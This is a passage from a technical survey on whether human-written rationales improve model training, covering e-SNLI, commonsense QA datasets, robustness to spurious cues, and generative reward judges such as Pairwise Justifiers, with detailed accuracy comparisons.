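When a model learns to match human highlights, missing a word that people marked does much more harm than selecting an irrelevant one. Human highlights on MultiRC kept their advantage over the full passage until about 40% of the marked words were missing, whereas adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. If a question asks how many friends Susan called and the selector leaves out the word "five", the second model, which sees only the selected words, cannot answer. The best MultiRC variant therefore put five times as much weight on the words people had marked, selected whole sentences, and tagged the selected words as important instead of hiding the others. It found 78% of the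 words people had marked, up from 53%, while the share of its selections that people had also marked rose only from 42% to 45%.

The gain on MultiRC is about three points, and the one on e-SNLI is not statistically significant. Carton and colleagues trained 72 variants each for MultiRC and FEVER and reported the best, so the reported gains are probably slightly too high. On MultiRC, BERT answered incorrectly from about a quarter of the human highlights alone, including some cases that it got right from the full passage. Carton and colleagues tried to improve the results by ignoring these misleading highlights in training, but accuracy barely changed on MultiRC and fell by about a point on the other two tasks, possibly because less training data remained.

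### How e-SNLI was collected

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) was the largest early experiment with free-text rationales. It added rationales to the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which contains about 570,000 sentence pairs, each a premise and a hypothesis. A pair is labeled entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral otherwise. In one pair labeled contradiction, the premise describes an adult in black holding a stick, and the hypothesis describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The human rationale is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

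Camburu and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them each sentence pair with its label. The workers were therefore explaining a label they had been given rather than reporting how they had reached their own. They first highlighted the essential words and then wrote a rationale that used at least half of them. For entailment, they had to highlight at least one word in the premise, and for contradiction, at least one in each sentence. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. Software in the browser rejected rationales that were under three words long or that copied one of the sentences.

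Many workers still used formulas such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues searched for these, found them in 11% of cases, and had new rationales written for those cases. They then graded a sample of 1,000 by hand and found that 9.6% were wrong or uninformative. The rate was 19.6% for entailment, where the hypothesis often repeats part of the premise and there isn't much to explain, compared with 7.3% for neutral and 9.4% for contradiction.

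Part of the motivation was that SNLI labels are easy to guess from the wording of the hypothesis alone. The people who wrote the hypotheses tended to use certain words with certain labels, so "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. A model that saw only the hypothesis got 66 of 100 test labels right, but when the same kind of model had to write rationales from the hypothesis alone, only about 7 of 100 were correct. A correct rationale is therefore much harder to reach by a shortcut than a correct label, but a model trained on rationales may still use the shortcut when it chooses a label.

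### Explaining after the label or before it

Camburu and colleagues built two kinds of model, neither of which received human rationales at test time. In the predict-then-explain design, a network turns the two sentences into a list of numbers, a classifier chooses the label from those numbers, and a text generator writes a rationale from the same numbers and the label. Training minimizes

α · (label loss) + (1 − α) · (rationale loss)

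with α at 0.6, the value that gave the best accuracy on held-out data. The weighting is there because a rationale has many more words than a label. If rationales teach the network anything about how sentences relate, the shared numbers should improve and the labels with them. They did not. Accuracy was 84.01% without rationales and 83.96% with them, well within the variation between runs.

In the explain-then-predict design, one network writes a rationale from the two sentences, and a second reads only that rationale and chooses the label. Accuracy fell to 81.59% in a simple version and 81.71% in one whose first network could look back at individual words. The quality of the generated rationales limited accuracy, since the second network reached 96.83% when it read human rationales. That higher figure mostly shows how thoroughly the human rationales reveal the label.

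Explaining first did produce better rationales. Camburu and colleagues graded the first 100 test items and found 64% of the rationales correct in the better explain-then-predict system. Under predict-then-explain, the figure was 35%, counting only items with the right label, so most of that system's right labels came with a wrong or incomplete reason. In one example, one sentence described a doctor and her assistant looking through medical manuals, and the other described a man eating a sandwich. A model correctly chose contradiction, but its stated reason was that nobody can look "at a medical and a book at the same time".

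Rationales also had little effect on transfer to other datasets. The predict-then-explain model trained on SNLI reached 57.16% accuracy on MultiNLI, which covers more varied kinds of text, compared with 57.00% without rationales. Even among the MultiNLI items it labeled correctly, under 2% of its rationales were correct.

These models were small recurrent networks, but results were similar or worse with stronger models. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (Yao, Sen and colleagues, 2023) trained T5, a Google language model, to produce both an answer and a rationale on two sets of commonsense questions. Accuracy fell from 69.5% to 64.6% on one set and from 57.2% to 51.3% on the other.

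### What the large gains on commonsense questions measured

Both of those question sets come with crowdsourced rationales. The first collection of rationales, CoS-E, appeared in 2019 and has versions for questions with three and five answer options. ECQA followed in 2021 with new rationales for the five-option questions, which explain why the right option is right and why each of the others is wrong. For example, one question asks what you are waiting alongside in a reception area, and the right answer is "people". CoS-E's rationale just repeats the question with the answer inserted, while ECQA's adds that you can't wait along with a motel or a chair.

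*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) examined whether such rationales give people any background knowledge. Rationales in ECQA did so clearly more often than those in CoS-E, though the exact figures depend on how one asks. The share is 88% for ECQA and 7% for CoS-E in the abstract, but 93% and 12% in the introduction. In the detailed results, annotators who compared the two sets on 120 questions found background knowledge in 85.8% of ECQA rationales and 30.0% of CoS-E rationales. When the researchers themselves classified all 1,221 rationales in CoS-E's validation set, they found background knowledge in 11.6%. The rationale for 119 of those 1,221 questions is "Rivers flow trough valleys", apparently because workers used the sentence as a placeholder.

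In the best-known result from this work, including only 5% of the rationales in training raised accuracy from 40.68% to 59.89% on CoS-E and from 54.95% to 86.35% on ECQA, relative gains of 47.22% and 57.14%. The CoS-E result covers only the 59 questions whose rationales gave background knowledge without leaking the answer. The ECQA result covers the whole test set, which was not filtered for leakage, and annotators judged that 83% of the ECQA rationales they examined gave away the answer. When people saw only the rationale and the options, without the question, they could pick the right answer 78% of the time.

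In both cases, the trained model and the baseline both received a human rationale with every test question. The baseline had never seen rationales in training, and adding them lowered its accuracy on the full CoS-E set from 57.0% to 46.1%. Part of the reported gain therefore came from the trained model being used to inputs that contain rationales. The useless CoS-E rationales, such as "This word is most relevant", roughly show how large that part is. On questions with these rationales, training on 5% of the rationales still raised accuracy by almost 9 points, from 46.0% to 54.7%, compared with 19 points for the 59 good ones.

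Training on rationales lowered accuracy when the models had to answer without them. Accuracy fell from 57.0% to about 54% after training with 5% of the rationales from either CoS-E or ECQA. With all of the rationales, it fell to 48.2% for CoS-E and 38.1% for ECQA. The last two figures are partly an artifact, since those models had never seen a question without a rationale, but nothing in the experiment suggests that rationales taught the models to answer better without them.

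A model can learn a shortcut even from good rationales. ECQA's rationales always begin with the right option. A model trained on 5% of them in their original order scored 93.9% on test questions when the test rationales were also in that order, but 76.7% when Sun and colleagues shuffled the sentences in the test rationales. They had shuffled the ECQA rationales in both training and testing for the results above.

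Their clearest evidence that a model can use background knowledge comes from QuaRTz, a set of two-option questions paired with general statements that don't reveal the answer. For example, to decide whether a box of feathers is lighter than a box of bricks, the model reads that denser substances weigh more for the same volume. Accuracy was 70.9% without statements in training or testing, and 81.5% with statements for every question in both. It was 67.9% after training with only 5% of the statements, so a few rationales weren't enough here. A model trained with all the statements but tested without them scored 64.7%.

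### Which rationales help a model that reads them

Yao and colleagues ranked five datasets by how much their rationales help a model that gets them as input. They measured the benefit in two ways and added the results. One is the gain in accuracy for a model that has rationales in both training and testing, and the other is the change when a model trained without rationales suddenly gets them at test time. For T5, the accuracies were:

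| Dataset | No rationales | Rationales in training and testing | Rationales in testing only | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 57.2% | 98.9% | 74.6% | +0.59 |
| CoS-E, five options | 60.8% | 80.3% | 61.0% | +0.20 |
| CoS-E, three options | 69.5% | 87.8% | 64.5% | +0.13 |
| e-SNLI | 90.7% | 98.1% | 67.6% | −0.16 |
| ComVE | 88.0% | 94.9% | 52.7% | −0.28 |

ComVE asks which of two sentences goes against common sense. The ranking was the same for BART, a language model from Facebook, and Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the score measures the quality of the rationales. But other things also affect the score. ECQA's rationales usually name the answer, which is enough to explain a score near 99%. And a model that already gets 90.7% right on e-SNLI can gain at most 9.3 points, so rationales for an easy task can't score high. The safest result seems to be that models trained with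 rationales could use all five sets, including the CoS-E rationales that people found nearly worthless.

Within e-SNLI, the score depends heavily on the label. For T5 it was +0.13 on entailment, −0.48 on neutral and +0.09 on contradiction. For BART it was +0.02, −0.23 and −0.27. Most of the harm was to models given rationales only at test time, whose accuracy on neutral pairs fell by more than 40 points. Yao and colleagues suspect that negation is the cause. People tend to explain a neutral label by denying an inference, as in "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother", and a model not trained on rationales may mistake the denial for a contradiction. ComVE's rationales, which ranked last, also contain many negations.

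Yao and colleagues did not test this hypothesis directly, and the workers' different highlighting rules for each label may also have contributed. The rationales for neutral pairs do not seem to have been simply worse. In Camburu and colleagues' hand grading, neutral rationales had the fewest errors and entailment rationales the most. This is nearly the reverse of how much they helped, which suggests that a rationale can be correct by a person's standards and still mislead a model.

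### Robustness to misleading cues

Even if rationales don't raise accuracy on ordinary test data, they might stop a classifier from relying on cues that happen to go with a label. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested this idea most thoroughly in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They trained over 700 models, using six versions of T5, BART and GPT-2 with 140 to 774 million parameters. They compared models that predict only a label with "self-rationalization" models that predict the label and then write a human-style rationale. Training sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples for SNLI and from 1,000 to 7,598 for the commonsense questions.

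They measured robustness in several ways. One was to find words that often appear with a particular label in the training data, then collect the test items where those words suggest the wrong label. SNLI has 3,496 such cues, while the commonsense questions have only 43. They also had two outside test sets for SNLI. HANS tests whether a model predicts that a hypothesis follows whenever it reuses the premise's words, and CAD contains sentence pairs that people edited to change the label.

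Writing rationales helped when there was little training data. BART-large, trained on 1,000 SNLI pairs, gained 1.1 points on the ordinary test set, 1.8 on CAD and 2.0 on the items with misleading words. Shuffling the rationales between pairs turned those gains into losses of 0.6, 2.1 and 2.5 points, so the gains depended on the rationales' content. HANS was an exception, but the models scored close to chance there.

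With more data, the effect tended to reverse. Learning to write rationales from larger training sets made most of the SNLI models rely more on misleading words, with BART-large the main exception. With rationales, both T5 models did worse on HANS at every training set size. Results on the commonsense questions were less consistent, but rationales tended to hurt the smaller models and both T5 models at the full 7,598 examples. Within each family, rationales usually helped the larger model more or hurt it less. Ross and colleagues reasonably caution against drawing general conclusions from SNLI alone, as much of the earlier literature did.

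The effect on accuracy also depended on the kind of reason the model wrote. ECQA's rationales have a part that supports the right answer and a part that rejects the wrong ones. When BART-large was trained on 1,000 questions, writing only the supporting part raised its accuracy by 2.2 points from 48.3%. Writing only the rejections lowered it by 4.1 points. Writing both parts lowered it by 2.3 points, even though the complete ECQA rationales top Yao and colleagues' ranking when a model reads them. Cutting all the rationales to the same maximum length did not remove the losses.

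Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, using much the same kind of training, in which the model learns to give an answer and a free-text rationale for it. The type of cue may explain the difference. Ludan and colleagues planted artificial cues in the training data, then tested the models on data without them. People have no reason to mention a planted cue in a rationale, so their rationales consistently direct the model to other features. The natural cues in SNLI, by contrast, are often words that belong in the rationale. For example, "sleeping" is one of the strongest signs of a contradiction in the dataset, and a person would also mention it when explaining why a swimming dog isn't asleep. Learning to write that rationale could make the model rely more on the cue. Neither group tested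 this explanation, but it would account for both results.

Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, got a small but solid gain from the full set of 550,000 SNLI pairs by not asking the model to write anything. They used the free-text rationales to decide which words BERT should attend to. Attention weights determine how much each word contributes when the model combines information from the whole input, and they add up to 1. If a rationale mentions m different words of the input, leaving out common words such as "the", each of those words gets a target weight of 1/m and all other words get 0. For a premise about a wet brown dog swimming and a hypothesis about a dog sleeping in his bed, the rationale is that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims, so the targets fall on "dog", "sleeping" and "swims". Training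 then minimizes

label loss + (λ / H) · Σ (attention weight − target weight)²

where the sum runs over the words and over H separate attention mechanisms in the model's last layer, and λ sets the importance of the second term. Stacey and colleagues found that it was best to guide only three of these mechanisms and leave the others free. At test time, the model sees only the two sentences.

Averaged over 25 runs, accuracy rose by 0.40 points on SNLI, from 89.77% to 90.17%. It rose by 0.79 points on the SNLI items that a model can't get right from the hypothesis alone, and by 0.84 and 0.91 points on two parts of MultiNLI. The gain on HANS was larger, at 1.59 points, but less certain, and accuracy did not improve on ANLI, a deliberately difficult dataset. Shuffling the target weights lowered accuracy below the baseline on SNLI and MultiNLI, so the words in the rationales carried information.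 DeBERTa, a stronger model, gained only 0.10 points on SNLI, although it started from 92.59% and had less room to improve.

Stacey and colleagues also rebuilt an earlier system that writes several rationales and predicts from them. It gained more on SNLI than attention guidance did, 1.02 points, but lost 0.85 on MultiNLI and needed about four times as many parameters. Of the two methods, only attention guidance improved results on both datasets. To do so, it discards most of what distinguishes a free-text rationale from a highlight, reducing "a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims" to a list of three words.

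More recent work on images also suggests that how a rationale is used in training can matter as much as what it contains. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that adding a rationale loss to the label loss often fails because the two losses pull the model's parameters in different directions, though Stacey and colleagues' results show that it can work. Tao and Shokri instead alternate between the two losses. One step trains the whole network on labels, and the next adjusts a single added layer so that the network's internal representation of the full image resembles its representation of the highlighted part.

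In one experiment, networks learned to tell drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which had round ones, and were then tested on plain triangles and circles. With 50 training images, highlights raised accuracy from 58.7% to 77.2%. With 1,000 images the gain was smaller, from 84.6% to 91.6%, and when nine tenths of the 1,000 belonged to one class, there was no gain. Ross and colleagues also found larger benefits with less data.

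### From classifiers to judges

The robustness results are the most relevant to judges of open-ended quality, which also take shortcuts, such as preferring longer or better-formatted answers. They suggest that training a judge to write human rationales will not by itself remove a shortcut, and could even strengthen one if annotators often mention the cue. The results also suggest that the gain should be largest when preference pairs are scarce. HelpSteer2-Preference has 7,118 pairs, close to the size at which rationales tended to hurt Ross and colleagues' smaller models on commonsense questions. But the largest model in that experiment had 774 million parameters, and the HelpSteer2 judges had 70 billion. If larger models do benefit more, rationales might start to hurt only with a much larger dataset, or not at all.

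The loss in accuracy from explaining first may not carry over to generative judges either. In Camburu and colleagues' design, the second network saw only the rationale, so it had nothing else with which to correct an error there. A generative judge can still read both responses when giving its verdict, and it can ignore a poor rationale. That protects its accuracy but makes it more likely that the verdict won't follow from the rationale.

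Reasons that reject the wrong answer did badly in these experiments, which is a concern for judges because annotators often explain a preference by naming a fault in the losing response. But to reject four wrong options in a commonsense question, a person has to write about things that have little to do with the right one. When two responses are compared, a fault in one is there in the text and counts directly in favor of the other. It would be easy to test whether a judge learns more from the winner's merits or the loser's faults by splitting the rationales as Ross and colleagues did.

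Label quality may make the largest difference. Zaidan and colleagues' annotators matched the known labels of film reviews 92% to 97% of the time, so a rationale could do little more than help the classifier reach an undisputed answer. In HelpSteer2, annotators' raw preferences agreed only moderately, and part of the disagreement was probably about what makes a response good. A rationale can sometimes show whether two annotators disagreed about the facts or about the importance of brevity, which a label can't show. None of the classifier experiments tested whether a model can learn from that information, because their tasks had only one standard of correctness.

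## What happens when a judge is trained to write out human reasons?

The most direct way to use human rationales is to train a generative judge to imitate them. The hope is that if it explains its choices as people do, it will also choose as they do.

The standard loss depends much more on how well the model predicts the annotator's words than on whether it gets the verdict right. HelpSteer2 rationales average about 100 words, or perhaps 130 tokens. Suppose the model gives each of the annotator's tokens a probability of 30%. The rationale then adds about 157 to the loss, while a verdict the model can only guess adds 0.69. Raising the model's confidence in the right verdict from 50% to 90% lowers the loss by 0.59. Raising the probability it gives each of the annotator's tokens from 30% to 31% lowers the loss by 4.3, about seven times as much.

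### The Pairwise Justifier experiments

Wang and colleagues ran the clearest test of imitation in October 2024, using their HelpSteer2-Preference data and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They call the resulting judges Pairwise Justifiers. In the main version, the judge learned from up to three annotators' rationales per item and saw each pair in both orders, so that it gained nothing by favoring one position. The other versions left something out. The scores are percentages on RewardBench, and the overall score is the mean of the four categories:

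| What the judge learned to write | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rationales, up to three per item | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| Full rationales, one per item | 86.1 | 96.1 | 71.7 | 89.5 | 87.2 |
| Full rationales, pairs in one order only | 86.8 | 95.8 | 76.1 | 89.5 | 86.0 |
| Only the sentence stating the preference | 88.4 | 96.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 |
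| Only the label, Response 1 or 2 | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| *Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, no further training* | 84.0 | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| *Best scalar reward model* | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

The judge trained on labels alone did best of the five. Shortening the text made little difference. The sentence stating the preference averages about 20 words, and about half of these sentences contain the word "because". In the shortened version, the judge names the winner first, so any reason it gives comes too late to influence the verdict.

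With 2,985 test items, chance alone could easily move an overall score by half a point, so the 0.3-point difference between the full and the short text means very little. The label-only judge's 1.9-point lead is probably real. Its 6-point lead in the Reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code, accounts for 1.5 of the 1.9 points. The judge that imitated full rationales did slightly worse on Reasoning than the same model without further training.

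On Chat-Hard, by contrast, full rationales did better, scoring 82.2% to 80.0%, a difference of about ten of the 456 items. In this category the judge has to tell a great answer from a merely good one, which Wang and colleagues consider the closest match to their annotators' task. Imitating the annotators may therefore not have hurt performance on the kind of judgment they had made themselves, and it hurt mainly on subjects they had seldom written about.

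The 6-point gap between the model trained on full rationales (88.1%) and the best scalar reward model (94.1%) overstates the harm of imitating human reasons. The scalar model had also learned from separate helpfulness ratings and from the strength of each preference, and Wang and colleagues then extrapolated its weights beyond the end of training. A plain scalar reward model trained from scratch on the preference labels reached 91.5%. The model trained on full rationales scored 1.9 points below one trained on labels in the same pairwise format, which scored 1.5 points below the plain scalar model. The remaining 2.6 points come from additional information and tuning that no Pairwise Justifier received.

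Using several rationales per item raised the overall score from 86.1% to 88.1%. The whole gain came from Chat-Hard, which rose from 71.7% to 82.2%, and Safety, which rose slightly. Wang and colleagues think the judge benefited from seeing more varied reasoning for the same choice. It may also have helped that three people rarely phrase a complaint the same way, so whatever their texts have in common is more likely to be substance than style.

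However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rationales, because the larger set also contains more items. It has 24,698 rationales at 2.71 per item, or about 9,100 items, while the smaller set has 6,618. Most of the extra items seem to be ones that Wang and colleagues otherwise excluded because the annotators' preferences averaged out to a tie. If so, the judge also received some 2,500 additional close comparisons, along with the verdicts of individual annotators who disagreed with each other. Both could help with Chat-Hard even if the judge learned nothing from the reasons themselves. Longer training is a less likely explanation, since going through the data twice changed little in early trials.

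### Why the label alone may have won

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can work out for itself why one response is better, and that it does this better when it doesn't have to base its choice on a human explanation. They warn that their dataset was small, general in subject and written with little guidance, and that different data could lead to a different conclusion. Their explanation is plausible but hard to test, because it doesn't identify what is wrong with the human text.

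The imbalance in the loss is a more specific possible explanation, and it may even have affected which judges were tested on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues saved a copy of each model every ten steps, then tested the last copy and the three with the lowest held-out loss. For a judge that imitates full rationales, that loss presumably also depends mostly on wording, so the copy that best predicted the annotators' phrasing may not have been the best at choosing. For the label-only judge, a low loss is much more closely tied to good choices.

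Annotators also leave out most of the work behind their judgments. Suppose Response 2 gives 37 × 48 as 1,766. An annotator checks this with a calculator, gets 1,776, and writes "Response 2 has the wrong answer". A judge that imitates this sentence learns to declare an error without first doing the multiplication. A judge trained only on labels doesn't write out the multiplication either, but it can base its verdict on an overall impression that something is wrong. The imitating judge has to name a specific error first, and its verdict will tend to follow from that error whether or not the error is real. This would explain why human text did the most harm in mathematics and code, where a judgment often depends on steps that annotators don't write down.

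The pairwise format is probably a handicap too, although it can't explain the differences among the five Pairwise Justifiers, because they all use it. Wang and colleagues point out that choosing between two responses implicitly means scoring both and comparing the scores, whereas a scalar reward model has to learn only the scoring. The order of the responses also matters, and showing each pair in both orders added 1.3 points. A scalar reward model doesn't need this correction because it reads one response at a time.

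These explanations imply different remedies. If wording is the problem, it should help to give the verdict more weight in the loss or to rewrite all the rationales in a uniform style before training. If missing steps are the problem, neither change would do much, but training on rationales in which annotators wrote out their calculations should produce better judges of mathematics. Camburu and colleagues gave the label extra weight in their e-SNLI experiments, but the rationales still did not improve accuracy. Their rationales came after the label, however, so the result is weak evidence about a judge that writes its reasons first.

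### Newer data and smaller judges

Imitation has had a second test with data that meet some of Wang and colleagues' reservations. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used it as a baseline for a method of their own. They took 12,000 items from HelpSteer3-Preference, whose annotators were more specialized and wrote only a sentence or two. They then fine-tuned two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma3-12B, to produce the human rationale followed by the preferred response. The scores below are averages over seven benchmarks:

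| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitation of human rationales, 12,000 pairs | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Outcome-only training, 60,000 pairs | 65.9 | 67.4 |

Learning to imitate human reasons made the smaller judge, Qwen3-4B, worse and the larger one, Gemma3-12B, better. Qwen3-4B gained only 0.2 points on held-out HelpSteer3 items, even though they closely resemble the training data. It lost 4.7 points on RM-Bench and 6.1 on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Gemma3-12B gained 3.1 points on HelpSteer3 and 8.8 on RewardBench 2. RewardBench 2 exaggerates the changes because it counts an item as correct only if the judge prefers the best response to each of three others.

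Something other than size may explain why the two models' results differ. Gemma3-12B started at 44.1% on RewardBench 2, compared with 52.3% for the smaller Qwen3-4B, so it had more to gain from any training in comparing responses. Qwen3-4B's own reasons may also have been more useful than the short human ones it learned to copy. With only two models, from different developers, there's no way to tell which explanation is right.

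Outcome-only training did better on both models, but it used five times as many pairs, including some on mathematics, safety and creative writing. A fairer comparison is with a judge trained on the same 12,000 items but rewarded for agreeing with the human rationales instead of copying them. It averaged 65.9% on Qwen3-4B and 66.6% on Gemma3-12B, which suggests that the rationales contained useful information and that imitation was a poor way to learn it. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Li and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on the labels alone, so their results can't show whether the rationales or the fine-tuning itself hurt the smaller judge.

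*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compares training on reasons and labels with training on labels alone, for models that judge how persuasive images are. Training on both gave the highest balanced accuracy on three of four models and came close to label-only training on the fourth. The differences were small, however. On one model the scores were 74.8% and 74.6%, each with a margin of more than a point. Models trained on labels alone also did not learn to explain themselves well. When the label-only version of Gemma had to give reasons, they agreed with its verdict only about 81% of the time. A developer who needs explanations might therefore train on reasons as well, even if this adds little accuracy.

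### Critiques that models write

The wording problem shrinks if the judge writes its own training text, because a model gives high probability to text in its own style. If each token has a probability of 80%, a 130-token text adds about 29 to the loss instead of 157, so adjusting the phrasing can reduce the loss much less. Critique-out-Loud (Ankner and colleagues, 2024) and Critic-RM, which Yu and colleagues introduced in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (2025), use machine-written critiques in roughly this way.

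In both systems, the model writes a critique, as a generative judge does, and also produces a numerical score that a developer can use like a scalar reward model's. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes these critiques as mainly a by-product of scoring, with little advice that a writer could use to revise the response. That is a drawback for revision but suits scoring, because the critique only has to bring out whatever the score should depend on, in any style.

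The developer of such a system has to decide whose critiques the scoring part should learn from. A stronger model can supply more accurate critiques, but the judge will have to use its own once it is deployed. If the scoring part was trained on critiques that are nearly always right, it will rely too heavily on the judge's own. In the e-SNLI experiments, the network that chose a label from a rationale was far less accurate with machine-written rationales than with human ones. Training on the judge's own critiques helps the scoring part account for how often they are wrong, but it also means learning from some bad reasons.

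Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, gave reward models critiques to read instead of training them to write their own. They added critiques from several language models to preference data, trained reward models on it starting from three different pretrained models, and compared each with a version that had no critiques. Because a scalar reward model only reads the critique, its training loss doesn't include predicting the critique's wording. But when a stronger model also supplies critiques for the test items, part of any gain comes from that model. The relevant comparisons are then with the stronger model used directly as a judge and with the small reward model on its own.

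None of this shows that machine-written critiques contain better reasons than human ones. They also differ from human rationales in style, length and how much of the reasoning they spell out, and each of these differences could make them easier to learn from. To isolate the effect of who wrote the critiques, an experimenter would have to train the same judge separately on human and machine-written critiques of the same pairs, matched for length and rewritten in the same style.

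### Does writing a reason help on matters of taste?

Writing helps a judge check a calculation because each line builds on the one before. Nobody has a comparable procedure for deciding which of two poems is better. The best-known evidence that reasons also help with such judgments comes from WritingPreferenceBench, introduced in *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025).

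The benchmark has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, ranging from poetry and fiction to advertising copy and speeches. Twenty language models wrote the texts. Ying and colleagues filtered out about 15% of them for factual errors, serious grammatical faults or failure to follow the prompt, so that the rest would differ mainly in creativity, style and emotional effect. Eleven trained annotators scored the texts from 0 to 3. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

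Ying and colleagues contrast 81.8% accuracy for generative judges with 52.7% for scalar reward models, but the first figure is the English score of the best of three generative judges, and the second is the average of four scalar models over both languages. The three generative judges average about 65% over both languages. In English, the best scalar model scored 62.6% and a generative judge with 14 billion parameters scored 62.5%, so the evidence that writing reasons helps comes mostly from a single judge.

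That judge is a version of RM-R1, a family of models that learn to reason before their verdict mainly through outcome-only training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, report only 52.6% for an RM-R1 judge of the same size on a benchmark they abbreviate WPB. WPB is WritingPreferenceBench, but the judges are different. The one with 81.8% started from Qwen2.5-7B, and the one with 52.6% started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that had already learned to reason at length by copying the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Ying and colleagues tested that version as well, along with several other judges that appear in both papers:

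| Judge | English, Ying and colleagues | Chinese, Ying and colleagues | Both languages combined | WPB score, Wang, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 from Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8 | 73.3 | 79.0 | not tested |
| RM-R1 from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.8 | 50.3 | 54.6 | 52.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 53.1 | 52.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7 | 62.7 | 64.7 | 63.7 |
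| OpenAI o3 | 48.1 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 62.3 |

The combined figures weight each language by its number of pairs. The two groups' results differ by only two points on the RM-R1 version they both tested, which resolves the apparent contradiction. Their results for Skywork and Gemini are also close. The 16-point gap on o3 is more worrying. Ying and colleagues ran o3 at its high reasoning setting, and the prompts probably differed, but neither seems enough to explain why o3 is a fairly good judge in one set of results and worse than guessing in the other.

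No second group has confirmed the 81.8%, and there are other reasons for caution. Ying and colleagues don't mention showing each pair in both orders, so a judge that favors one position could score too high or too low. Their table gives two unrelated scalar models the same English score in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. A judge could also score somewhat higher by favoring unusually long responses, because the preferred English texts vary about three times as much in length as the rejected ones and include more very long texts.

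Even if the figure is right, writing a reason can't be the whole explanation. Both 7B versions of RM-R1 reason before they choose, yet their English scores differ by 25 points. Ying and colleagues also tested 14 general-purpose models from 2025 as judges and found practically no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy (r = 0.08). Claude 4 Opus with extended thinking scored 61.0% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, a ByteDance model without extended thinking, scored 68.7%.

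Wang, Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern. RM-R1 training, which teaches a judge to write reasons that lead to correct verdicts, raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen's average score on seven benchmarks by about 5 points for the 7B model and 4 points for the 32B model. But it made almost no difference to how well they judged writing. On WritingPreferenceBench, the 7B model went from 51.6% to 52.6% and the 32B model from 63.9% to 63.7%. The larger model scored higher both before and after training.

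Imitating human reasons did not reliably help with judgments of taste either. Two of Li and colleagues' seven benchmarks cover writing. LitBench uses Reddit readers' preferences between stories, and WQ-Arena uses people's choices between pieces written by language models. After imitation training, Qwen3-4B lost 2.3 points on LitBench and gained 1.1 on WQ-Arena, while Gemma3-12B lost 3.3 and gained 1.8. The human rationales came from HelpSteer3, where annotators mostly explained why an answer was more correct or more helpful. Someone who prefers one story to another would give quite different reasons, and neither judge was trained on any of those.

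## Does it help to reward a judge for reaching the reasons people gave?

Imitation training rewards a judge mostly for matching an annotator's phrasing. Researchers have since tried letting the judge write a rationale in its own words. A second model checks how many of the annotator's points the rationale contains, and the judge earns a reward for those points as well as for the right verdict. In the oxygen example, "the list should start at a lower-case d" and "Response 2 ignores the requested markers" would earn the same credit.

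This avoids two of the earlier problems. The judge never reads the human rationale, so it can't copy the label from it. It can also do work that the annotator left out, such as multiplying the numbers itself before it marks an answer wrong.

### What the judge can learn when every verdict is right

Suppose a judge produces four judgments of one preference pair, and all four reach the right verdict. Under outcome-only training, their rewards are equal, so the judge learns nothing from the pair. If correct judgments instead keep their reward only when their rationales contain the annotator's reasons, and two of the four do, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and training makes the two judgments with the annotator's reasons more likely.

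Such groups are common once a judge is fairly good. If it gets a pair right 90% of the time, eight judgments of that pair will all be right 43% of the time. At 98% accuracy, the figure is 85%. As the judge improves, it therefore learns less from the same data under outcome-only training, whereas a reward for reasons can still separate good judgments from lucky ones.

The extra signal is only as reliable as the check that produces it. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores in a group, so small differences can count as much as large ones. If two rationales score 0.42 and the other two 0.40, the advantages are still +1, +1, −1 and −1. When all four are about equally good but the checking model scores two slightly higher because of their wording, the judge learns to favor that wording as strongly as it would learn a real difference in quality.

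### RationaleRM and the matching of single points

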